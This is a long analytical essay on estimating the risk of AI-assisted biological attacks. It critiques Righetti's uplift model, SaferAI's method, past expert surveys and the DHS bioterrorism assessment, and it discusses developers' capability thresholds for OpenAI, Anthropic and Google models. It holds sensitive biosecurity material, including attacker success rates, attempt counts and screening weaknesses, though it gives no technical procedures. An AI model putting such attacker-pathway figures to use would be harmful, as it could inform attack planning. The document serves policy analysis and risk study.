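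Righetti also applies the trial's gain of ten percentage points to real attackers without adjustment. Participants in the trial have three months, but Righetti estimates that only 32 per cent of attackers would keep going that long. If those who gave up sooner gained nothing, and those who stayed longer gained no more than the participants, laboratory success among science graduates would rise by about three points instead of ten. The second row of the table would then read 0.30 per cent. People who persist for a year might gain more than ten points, so the true adjustment could be smaller.

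The planning test has no visible effect, since operational success is the same in both columns. Righetti assumes that two changes cancel out. The AI system helps with obstacles outside the laboratory, but the people who get through the laboratory stage with its help are less exceptional than those who managed it unaided, and would otherwise do worse at the next stage. The reasoning is sound, but nothing suggests that the two effects are the same size.

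A trial of the size Righetti describes, with 100 participants in total, might not detect the threshold effect. Detecting a rise from 1 to 11 per cent with 80 per cent power requires about 87 participants in each group, according to the sample-size formula given earlier.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The published intervals come from a Monte Carlo simulation. Righetti gives every parameter a range as well as a central value. The simulation draws one random value from each range and multiplies the values together, repeating this to produce 100,000 results. When the results are sorted, the median is the middle one, and the 90 per cent credible interval runs from about the 5,000th to the 95,000th.

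The median of the simulation usually differs from the product of the central values. One reason is that most of the ranges are lopsided. Righetti often uses a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve if each step along the axis multiplies by ten. For example, deaths in an epidemic range from 100,000 to 10 million, and a lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million but a mean of about 2.7 million, because the largest epidemics raise the mean. The table's 2.5 million is therefore close to a mean, while its 0.3 per million for the intent of biology PhDs is a median, so multiplying them gives neither the mean nor the median of the result.

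Combining the groups has a similar effect. Righetti's median probabilities of a successful attack in a year, before escalation, are 0.35 per cent for biology PhDs, 0.1 per cent for science graduates and 0.05 per cent for others. These sum to 0.5 per cent, but the simulated median for all three groups together is 1 per cent. This is because each group has a small chance of a rate much higher than its median, and at least one group is more likely to have such a rate when there are three.

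Using the mean instead of the median changes the estimate a great deal. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths" are medians of the simulated results, but an expected value is a mean. If the results are roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply means of about 9,000 and 80,000 deaths a year. The AI capability would then add about 70,000 expected deaths a year, rather than the 12,000 that Righetti reports. The higher figure depends heavily on the worst few per cent of simulated cases, which are the least understood, so there is a case for reporting the median, but it should not be called an expected number of deaths.

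### Which parameter drives the spread

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. Righetti attributes the width of the intervals mainly to the intent of biology PhDs and to the chance of a very large epidemic. The published ranges allow a rough check of this. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each parameter's share of the variance is then proportional to the square of its range on the logarithmic scale. The shares for biology PhDs are as follows.

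| Parameter | 90% range | High end divided by low end | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 10 | 10% |
| Operational success | 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 2% |
| Intent | 0.03 to 3 per million | 100 | 38% |
| Escalation | 10% to 40% | 4 | 3% |
| Deaths | 0.1 to 10 million | 100 | 38% |

Intent and deaths together explain about three quarters of the variance, which supports Righetti's account. The probability of an epidemic does not depend on deaths, and intent alone explains about 60 per cent of the variance in that estimate.

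An uplift trial can measure laboratory success and little else in this table. Laboratory success accounts for a larger share of the variance for science graduates, about 21 per cent, because its range for them is wider. Even a trial that measured their laboratory success exactly would leave the interval for the deaths expected from this group nearly 90 per cent as wide on the logarithmic scale, so spending more on trials will not produce a precise estimate of yearly deaths.

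Trials look more useful for estimating how many times AI multiplies the risk. Escalation and deaths are the same with and without the AI capability, so they cancel out of the ratio, and so does the overall level of intent (the relative levels of the three groups still matter). A reader who thinks all of Righetti's intent rates are ten times too high can divide both probabilities by ten and still accept the multiplier. The absolute level matters when a government decides how much to spend on prevention, but a developer can learn a good deal from the ratio about whether its new model greatly increases the risk.

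Help with discovering more dangerous viruses would change those parameters too. In a second scenario, Righetti adds such help to the first two capabilities and raises escalation from 20 to 30 per cent and deaths per epidemic from 2.5 to 10 million. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year. Nearly all of the further increase comes from the assumed fourfold rise in deaths per epidemic, and there is no equivalent of an uplift trial to measure that rise.

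### Eleven reviewers

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts with differing published views and asked each reviewer to spend about five hours on the task. The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, then gave their own range for every parameter. After seeing the result the model calculated from their ranges, they gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that result. They then saw each other's answers and could revise their own.

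| | Yearly probability of an epidemic, without → with | Deaths per year, without → with | Deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Median of all reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 | 2,000 |

Righetti describes the medians as similar, if somewhat lower for some outputs. That is fair for each column of probabilities on its own, given intervals that span a factor of 30 or more. For the effect of AI, which is what the model is for, the agreement is weaker. The experts' medians imply that the capability triples the chance of an epidemic, where Righetti has it rising sevenfold, and that it adds a sixth as many deaths. (The last figure is fragile, because the difference between two medians from six people can shift a lot if one of them changes an answer.)

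Reviewers disagreed far more than a reader would infer from the medians. In several cases one reviewer's entire 90 per cent range for a parameter lay outside another's. Uncertainty also grew along the chain, with the reviewers' typical range covering about one order of magnitude for the number of actors, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for deaths.

The review is useful mostly for its comments. One reviewer wrote of the whole exercise, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Three reviewers had doubts about raising the estimate of intent in response to AI, and one of them called it too speculative. Five questioned whether operational success was a useful parameter to estimate. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely than others to turn to violence, and two thought they were more likely. Righetti sets this parameter ten times higher for biology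 PhDs than for science graduates.

Agreement with Righetti is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers before giving their own. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between informing reviewers and anchoring them, and points to the larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose respondents had not seen the model. Their median baseline was 0.3 per cent, twice Righetti's. But that survey asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, including accidental ones, while Righetti's model counts deliberate epidemics with more than 10,000. Righetti also used the survey's answers in choosing some of the model's parameters, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

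### SaferAI's general method

Righetti's model covers one scenario and assumes the result of a trial that nobody has run. SaferAI's method, published in December 2025, is meant to handle many scenarios and to update the estimates as real test results come in. Murray and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that together represent a large part of the risk, by combining kinds of attacker, target and method.
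2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at every step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that bear on particular quantities.
5. Have experts estimate how each quantity changes as the indicator rises.
6. Combine everything in a Monte Carlo simulation.

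The output is a claim such as "if a model scores above X, we are 90 per cent confident that yearly damage will exceed a billion dollars". Murray and colleagues argue that the risk model is worth building even before anyone adds numbers, because it shows which steps are bottlenecks and where another test would help most.

One tool they discuss for linking the steps is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. The links matter because success at one stage is often evidence of a person's ability, which also affects their chances at other stages. Suppose 2 per cent of science graduates are exceptionally able. Of these, 40 per cent succeed in the laboratory and 60 per cent would succeed outside it, while for other graduates the figures are 0.2 per cent and 10 per cent. Across all graduates, about 1 per cent succeed in the laboratory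 and 11 per cent would succeed outside it. A network with a node for ability correctly calculates that 0.50 per cent would succeed at both, because it accounts for the same people tending to do well at each stage. Multiplying the two averages would give only 0.11 per cent.

Murray and colleagues developed the method on cyberattacks, partly because AI is already raising the risk there and partly because the field is well suited to measurement. They say it may need adapting for other risks, including biological weapons. Righetti's model already has a scenario, a chain of parameters and a baseline. However, participants without the newest AI in Righetti's trial may still use models from 2023, so the baseline differs slightly from the one Murray and colleagues ask for.

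The fourth and fifth steps would take the most new work. Experts would have to link laboratory success to benchmark scores, separately for biology PhDs and science graduates, instead of assuming that a trial shows a gain of ten percentage points. They would need a different indicator for operational success, since no virology exam measures it. Intent would probably have no indicator. A biological version would also have to separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, which Righetti combines in a single rate. It would count harm in deaths, whereas the cyber models use dollars.

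### Objections to the chain

Treating linked stages as independent tends to make the final probability too low. Righetti calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, warned the reviewers about it, and raised the operational success rate by judgement to allow for it. Righetti did not model the correlation formally, so that the model would stay simple enough for readers to change. That seems reasonable for a model with six parameters, but readers cannot see how large the correction is, and the example above shows that a correction can change the probability by a factor of four.

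Another concern is that one scenario has to represent many. Righetti's classification has five kinds of attacker, five kinds of agent, four ways of obtaining one and four routes to harm. That makes 400 combinations, many far-fetched, and Righetti's model covers about two. Righetti argues that a narrow scope allows more depth, and that readers should treat the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system with these capabilities. The result is a lower bound only if the estimate for the chosen scenario is not too high, and the rate of intent in the appendix suggests that it could be. SaferAI's first step addresses the problem more directly, but every added scenario needs its own estimates, and for biology most of those would be guesses about intent.

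Righetti draws comparisons with heists, surgery and presidential plots, and says each time that the most distant ones are only bounds or sanity checks. The comparisons exclude some extreme answers, and critics can propose better comparisons, which they couldn't do with an unexplained guess. But bounds of 6 and 78 per cent leave a wide range, so the operational success rate in the table is still Righetti's judgement.

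Numbers such as "89,000 actors" also look far more exact than they are. Righetti addresses this by publishing the interval, 23,000 to 405,000, beside the median and offering an online version of the model in which readers can enter their own assumptions. Murray and colleagues concede that in a long chain of claims, high confidence in the conclusion requires very high confidence in each part, but they think intervals and simulation still let them make some claims with high confidence. Simulation covers only the uncertainty that the modeller has entered. The intervals therefore don't allow for a missing scenario or a reversed label, and the true uncertainty is larger than any of them by an unknown amount.

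Coarser units are one possible remedy. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that sorts likelihood and severity into broad bands, each covering one or more orders of magnitude. Such bands avoid false precision, but Righetti's baseline interval of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent would span three tenfold bands, and an assessor who had to pick one would leave out the other two. Rounding the estimate and keeping the interval loses less information. The result would be roughly one chance in 700 a year without the AI capability and one in 100 with it, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

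## Whether the estimates can be checked

It would be easier to trust an estimate such as Righetti's one chance in 700 a year if someone could compare it with what happened. Weather forecasters make this comparison all the time. They group days by the stated chance of rain and count how many in each group were wet. In a group of 100 days at 10 per cent, ordinary luck can produce anything from five to 16 wet ones. The Brier score sums up a whole record in one number:

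B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect record scores 0, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

For rare attacks, the score mostly measures luck. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic attack at 0.15 per cent and another at 1 per cent, which are roughly Righetti's figures without and with the AI capability. Each quiet year adds 0.000002 to the first forecaster's sum and 0.0001 to the second's. The first therefore leads until an attack happens, even if the second is right, and a third forecaster who puts the risk at zero does better than both. One attack would put the second forecaster ahead of the first, and reversing that would take about 173 more quiet years. Grouping forecasts doesn't help either, because at a yearly risk of 0.15 per cent, ten attacks would take about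 6,700 years on average.

### What quiet years can show

If the yearly probability of an attack is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 years, this chance is 5 per cent when p is 5.8 per cent, which gives the earlier upper limit of about 6 per cent. Hardly anyone in the debate about epidemics believes the rate is that high, so the limit does not resolve that debate. The table shows how slowly years without an attack build evidence for one forecaster over the other.

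| Quiet years | Chance if the risk is 0.15% | Chance if the risk is 1% | Evidence for the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 90.4% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 92.8% | 60.5% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 86.1% | 36.6% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 350 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 20 to 1 |

A reader who starts with even odds should move only to about 60/40 after 50 years without an incident. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 350 such years at constant risk, and nobody expects AI or biology to stay the same for that long. Three years without an incident after a model's release therefore provide almost no evidence that the model is safe.

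JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied the prediction of rare events in 2009. According to Righetti's summary, it found that testing predictions of events like bioterrorism against the past gives little evidence of how accurate the predictions are.

### The Lugar survey twenty years later

A few old forecasts cover periods that have now ended. Lugar (2005) published the answers of 85 of the 132 security experts approached for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. On average, they gave a 19.7 per cent chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" within five years, and 32.6 per cent within ten. The medians were 10 and 20 per cent. The survey also covered nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that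 none of the attacks the experts were asked about has happened since.

The average expert put the chance of an attack at 32.6 per cent, and so thought it more likely that there would be none, which is what happened. Booker and colleagues nevertheless call the experts' predictions poor. They find that the average five-year answers give roughly even odds of three five-year periods without an attack (for biology I get 52 per cent), and compare this to flipping a coin. That misreads the figure, which shows only that 15 years without an attack would have been unsurprising. In one comparison they count only answers of exactly zero as "correct". In another, meant to show the benefit of asking experts for ranges, they count every answer below 20 per cent. An answer of 25 per cent is wrong by both standards, although a decade without an attack cannot show that it was a mistake.

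Combining all four kinds of attack gives a slightly stronger test. If they were independent, the average answers would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a decade with none. Independence is doubtful, and if the risks tend to rise and fall together, that chance is higher. The experts may well have been too pessimistic, but an outcome with a one-in-five chance is too common to prove it. A decade without a biological attack does count heavily against the four respondents who put the chance of one at 97 per cent or more.

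Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but of 119 documents that cite it, Booker and colleagues class 105 as uncritical, including 15 that raised doubts about the numbers and then used them anyway. Only 14 mention how widely the answers varied. The most widely repeated figures may be a combined risk of "as high as 50%" over five years and 70 per cent over ten. Booker and colleagues could not find where these figures came from. Compounding the four medians as if the risks were independent gives 48 and 67 per cent, so that is a likely source, although Lugar says on the same page that one cannot combine them that way.

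### Counting attempts

Failed attacks are more common than successful ones, so they provide more data for estimates. Gupta and colleagues' threshold of 26 per cent for using a weapon comes from 89 past plots, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 18 to 36 per cent. None of those plots caused 100 casualties, so the true share that would is probably below about 3 per cent. These figures are measurements, but they describe past plotters with past tools, and the database includes only plots that somebody discovered.

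Counting past attempts could also test the estimated rates of intent, which trials can't measure. If Righetti's rates apply to everyone in each group, they imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide to make an epidemic virus, or more than 50 in two decades. The lower rate in the report's appendix implies about five in two decades. If only one attempt in five comes to light, investigators should be able to find about ten cases under the main rates and one under the lower rate. People who give up in the first week leave no trace, so researchers would have to agree on what counts as an attempt before they started looking. Even so, a few months of searching court records would provide more evidence about intent than another century without an attack.

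### The Homeland Security assessment

The US government once tried to calculate the whole risk of a biological attack. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. A contractor, Battelle, built the first assessment, which DHS completed in 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes this assessment, which covered 27 natural pathogens and one engineered one. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain step, to trace an attack from a group's decision to act, through its choice of target and agent, to the consequences. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for the branches. Separate models simulated the spread of disease and the harm, and the results were used to rank the agents by risk.

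According to the National Academies, DHS designed the assessment to sort agents into groups ranked by priority. The output of this complex assessment was therefore similar to a red, amber and green rating.

At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, reviewed the work. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), identifies mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, add that the disease models needed inputs that nobody had measured well enough for any agent on the list, a problem that more computing could not fix. The committee also found the tool opaque and hard to use, so officials could not easily compare ways of reducing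 the risk, which was its purpose. The committee unanimously agreed that DHS should not build later assessments on this one.

Their main objection was that the tree treated terrorists' choices like equipment failures. Parnell and colleagues give the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to the choice of those towers and to the choice of aircraft, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. I don't find this argument convincing. Any fully specified scenario is improbable, but a correct tree adds up thousands of them to get the total risk. The better objection is that the tree's probabilities stay fixed when the defender acts. If a government stockpiles treatment for one agent, a sensible attacker will pick another, so a tree with fixed branches will overstate the stockpile's benefit.

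The committee proposed three replacements. The first is a decision model in which the attacker and the defender both make choices, and chance determines only matters such as whether production succeeds. In the second, the defender invests with the attacker in mind, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts with whatever it bought. The third is a game between the two sides in which the consequences vary at random. All three calculate the attacker's action instead of taking an expert's guess as an input.

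This deals with the stockpile problem, but the analyst has to say what the attacker wants and assume that the attacker pursues it competently. That assumption suits a state programme better than a lone amateur. No one can check the output against events, and the tree's output had the same problem. DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that was credible, substantiated and actionable, but DHS itself would judge which ones met that standard.

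### Attackers who adapt

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, took the objection further. (Brown had served on the committee, and Cox is the critic of risk matrices.) They imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and picks the middle one, assuming that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two are too hard. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker read it. Another attacker trusts the defender's experts and tries whatever they rank as most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking accurate, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have followed that too.

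Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker's plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. A successful undefended attack kills a million people. The defender can spend everything on defending against B, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or split the money and cut the toll of either plan to 200,000. If the attacker has to choose without knowing whether either plan will work, B is the obvious choice. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't.

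| Expected deaths | Attacker chooses blind | Attacker can test B first |
|---|---|---|
| Defend B only | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Defend both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

In the right-hand column, Brown and Cox calculate that defending B alone saves 540,000 lives and defending both saves 576,000. They recommend robust decisions, meaning the option whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here is defending both. Splitting the money to defend both saves 60,000 fewer lives than defending B alone if the attacker is choosing blind, but 36,000 more if the attacker can test B. A defender who wants the fewest expected deaths should therefore split the money only if the chance that the attacker can test B is above 62.5 per cent. Brown and Cox doubt that anyone can supply such a probability about the attacker.

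Their second example concerns past data. Attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and those of type B only 11 per cent, so the defender strengthens defences against A. But elite attackers succeed 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while ordinary attackers succeed 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. B is easier for both groups and looked harder only because elite attackers mostly chose A. If the new defences push attackers towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Anyone who compares the past success rates of two biological methods without knowing who tried them risks the same mistake.

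The article argued against Barry Ezell and colleagues, who had defended multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as a useful first indicator. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes Ezell's reply that intelligence analysts estimating the probability of an attack already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answer that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample can refute a general claim.

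A counterexample refutes the claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly, but few people need it to be always right, and Ezell could fairly ask how often it goes wrong in practice. Brown and Cox also use probabilities for what the attacker will discover (0.6 and 0.4) to reach their 576,000, so their argument is only against probabilities that ignore the attacker's next move. Their harsher claim, that expert forecasts of political conflict are slightly worse than random guesses, rests on Philip Tetlock's 2005 work. Righetti cites a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues for the view that forecasting by judgement has shown promise where no good statistics exist.

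They advise finding out which investments would help most against many kinds of attack, instead of guessing where the risk is highest. For AI models, the warning applies most directly to estimates made one model at a time. If a government demands strong safeguards on the five models with the highest scores, some attackers will move to the sixth. The estimated risk from the five would then fall by more than the total risk, even though the estimates for those five are correct.

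### Laboratory accidents and relative risk

The dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger properties, suggests that accidents are no easier to estimate than attacks, even though they involve no adversary. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby put the chance that such work on a virulent, transmissible virus would start a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year. They started from recorded infections among workers in high-containment laboratories. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did such research, answered in 2015 with a figure equivalent to less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lynn Klotz then disputed Fouchier's calculation. Righetti cites that exchange as a case of experts reaching vastly different conclusions with similar models.

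The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. If they are estimates of the same quantity, at least one is wrong by a factor of at least the square root of that, about 1,800. Some of the gap may be real, because Fouchier was describing one well-protected laboratory, not an average one. But his figure depends on multiplying the reductions from several precautions. Three precautions that each fail once in 1,000 times will all fail together once in a billion times if their failures are independent. If a single unnoticed mistake defeats all three once in 100,000 times, the risk is 10,000 times higher.

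Gryphon Scientific, assessing this research for the US government in 2015, mostly compared risks instead of estimating their absolute level. It asked how much riskier a modified strain would be than an unmodified one in the same kind of laboratory. The unknown accident rate appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, as the overall level of intent does when Righetti's model gives a multiplier for AI. This was a sensible approach, since nobody could agree on the accident rate. It works only if the cancelled factor is the same on both sides, which it may not be if staff take more care with the modified strain. A government also can't decide whether to permit the work from a ratio alone, because a risk can double and still be negligible.

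### Parts that can be tested

Although nobody can check the final probability of an epidemic, several of the numbers that go into it can be checked fairly soon.

| Quantity | Possible check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of novices who complete a laboratory task | Randomised trial | Months |
| Date when a model reaches a given test score | Published results | Months to years |
| Share of suspicious orders that DNA sellers stop | Authorised, harmless test orders | Weeks |
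| Attempts per year | Court and intelligence records | Years, and never complete |
| Deaths if an attack causes an epidemic | Only natural epidemics, as a comparison | – |

Forecasters have already been wrong about the first two. They overestimated how many novices would succeed in Hong and colleagues' trial, and they expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did. These errors were in opposite directions, so no single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed both.

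Screening would be a good third test because the answer comes quickly. If sellers stopped 40 of 50 test orders, the true rate would probably lie between 67 and 89 per cent, so a forecast of 99 per cent would probably have been far too high. With a few dozen questions of this sort, organisers could compute meaningful Brier scores.

A good score on these questions is a reason to listen to someone's views on laboratory skill or screening, but a weaker reason to listen to their views on intent. The 15 best-scoring members of Parry and colleagues' panel still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak. An estimate can also omit the scenario that happens, even if every part that was tested is correct.

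Agreement between teams is another partial check, if the teams work separately. Righetti's reviewers were not fully independent, because they had already seen Righetti's figures. A more informative test would be to give two groups the same question and evidence, have each build its own model, and compare the results only at the end. Close agreement could still reflect shared mistakes, but a tenfold gap would show that at least one group was wrong by a factor of three or more.

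Consistency is the easiest thing to check, because the check doesn't depend on any event happening. The chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths cannot exceed the chance of one with more than 10,000. Lugar's experts put the chance of a biological attack at 19.7 per cent over five years, which at a constant rate implies 36 per cent over ten, close to the 32.6 per cent they gave. Their median for a chemical attack was 15 per cent over both five and ten years, which taken literally leaves no risk in the second five years. Slightly different numbers of people answered the two questions, so the medians may be inconsistent even if no individual's answers were. Lugar published only grouped charts, so nobody can now check each expert's pair of answers. Survey organisers should publish individual answers with the names removed.

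### What would refute a label

Most of these tests don't work on estimates expressed in words. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress warned that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). This warning is easier to check than most verbal ones because it has a date and implies a probability above 50 per cent. But it was also conditional, so when no such attack came, the commission could say either that it had been wrong or that the world had acted decisively.

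A "low" rating for an AI model has neither a date nor a probability. The rating looks right if nothing happens, and if someone uses the model in an attack, the developer can say that low never meant zero. A yearly probability of 0.15 per cent is barely easier to refute by waiting, and 50 years without an attack would be easily consistent with Righetti's interval of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. The probability is easier to test in other ways, because it implies a risk over ten years, and the risk model behind it implies a number of attempts and a success rate in the laboratory. Any of these may turn out to be wrong.

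Qualitative labels can be checked by whether they rank models in the right order. If a developer rates three models low, moderate and high for the help they give novices, a trial of all three should find the least uplift from the first and the most from the last. Randomly assigned labels would match the trial's order one time in six, so a match would be weak support for the ratings, but a clear reversal would be hard to reconcile with them. With five separately ranked models, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 120. The trial would have to be large enough to detect differences between the models, and the developer would have to publish the ratings before seeing the results.

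## From a score to a threshold and a decision

Developers must decide whether to release a model before anyone can test whether their labels rank models correctly. They therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards, and judge whether each new model has reached one.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biology, and Google DeepMind has one. The table shortens their wording, most of which Anterola and colleagues collected in July 2026. OpenAI's rating comes from Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), and Anthropic's ratings come from its September 2026 system card.

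| Threshold | What a model must do to reach it | A recent rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | GPT-6.2 (November 2026): reached |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering cycle without a person | GPT-6.2: not reached |
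| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026): reached |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitute for the rare specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to new weapons | Mythos 5.1: not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): not reached |

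A model that reaches High needs tighter security during development, and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For models at CB-1, Anthropic uses filters that check conversations in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model.

The companies also accept different evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical, and exploratory tests. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes an exploratory test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Anthropic used to name in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, its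 policy now calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Google's threshold refers to expected harm in reference scenarios, so it is the closest of the five to a measure of risk.

Some of these policies quantify harm, but none of their definitions quantifies probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. But *enables* is vague, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that High might refer to 0.01 per cent of novices or to all of them. In the earlier illustration, people with basic training make five attempts a year. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people, a model that enabled 0.01 per cent of those attempts to succeed would add 0.5 expected deaths a year,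 and one that enabled all of them to succeed would add 5,000.

### Treating a model as High without proof

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses software on its own, as High for biology. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High the following month.

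This is a "cannot rule out" rule. Normally, anyone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous, but under this rule the developer has to show that the model is safe enough to do without the safeguards. The rule makes sense when a missed danger would cost far more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, F the cost of restricting a harmless model, and M the cost of leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. Restriction has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)F, which means

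p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer restricts 20 models that each have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. On average, 18 are harmless and two are dangerous, so nine in ten restrictions are false alarms. If F is the harm from one false alarm, the false alarms do 18F of harm, but restricting the two dangerous models prevents 38F if the restrictions work.

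OpenAI has not said how unlikely the capability must be before the company rules it out. No one can show that the probability is zero, and even Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to exclude a doubling. Without a stated cut-off, nearly every capable model gets the same label. OpenAI has treated GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 all as High.

OpenAI also builds the rule into its scoring. GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists released in October 2026, uses the same weights (the numbers learned in training) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. It scored 78.3 per cent on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, just below OpenAI's indicative mark of 80 per cent for High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 85.0 per cent. This assumes the worst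 about what the model would have said. That is sensible for a safety test, since Astra, which has the same weights but refuses more often, scored only 63.3 per cent on the same questions.

GPT-Rosalind-6 scored above the mark for High on three of the four tests, so its rating does not depend on this test. Small errors could change other ratings. On the day of the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's score on SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not.

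### Mythos 5 and the wording of CB-2

Anthropic made a harder judgement in June 2026 about Mythos 5, which it released to the public with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5. In the system card, Anthropic judges that the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but calls this "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

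These two conclusions are compatible only because Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2. In April, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic said then that many models already gave significant help if the phrase was taken literally, and that it would probably revise the wording. By June, a model had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among its policy changes.

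Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the April threshold on a literal reading. Anthropic had announced the revision before this release, and a threshold that most new models already exceed is of little use. But neither version of the threshold includes a number, so outsiders cannot tell how much more capable a model now has to be to cross it.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from disease. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to write a plan using Mythos 5. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist, which Anthropic takes to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that interpretation,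 since generalists would take the top two places one time in five if specialists had no advantage. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show that specialists would have had an advantage without it.

But other evidence suggested a lower risk. Five teams planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and every plan had a critical gap. Reviewers found that the model proposed overcomplicated designs, was weak at generating new ideas and recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes.

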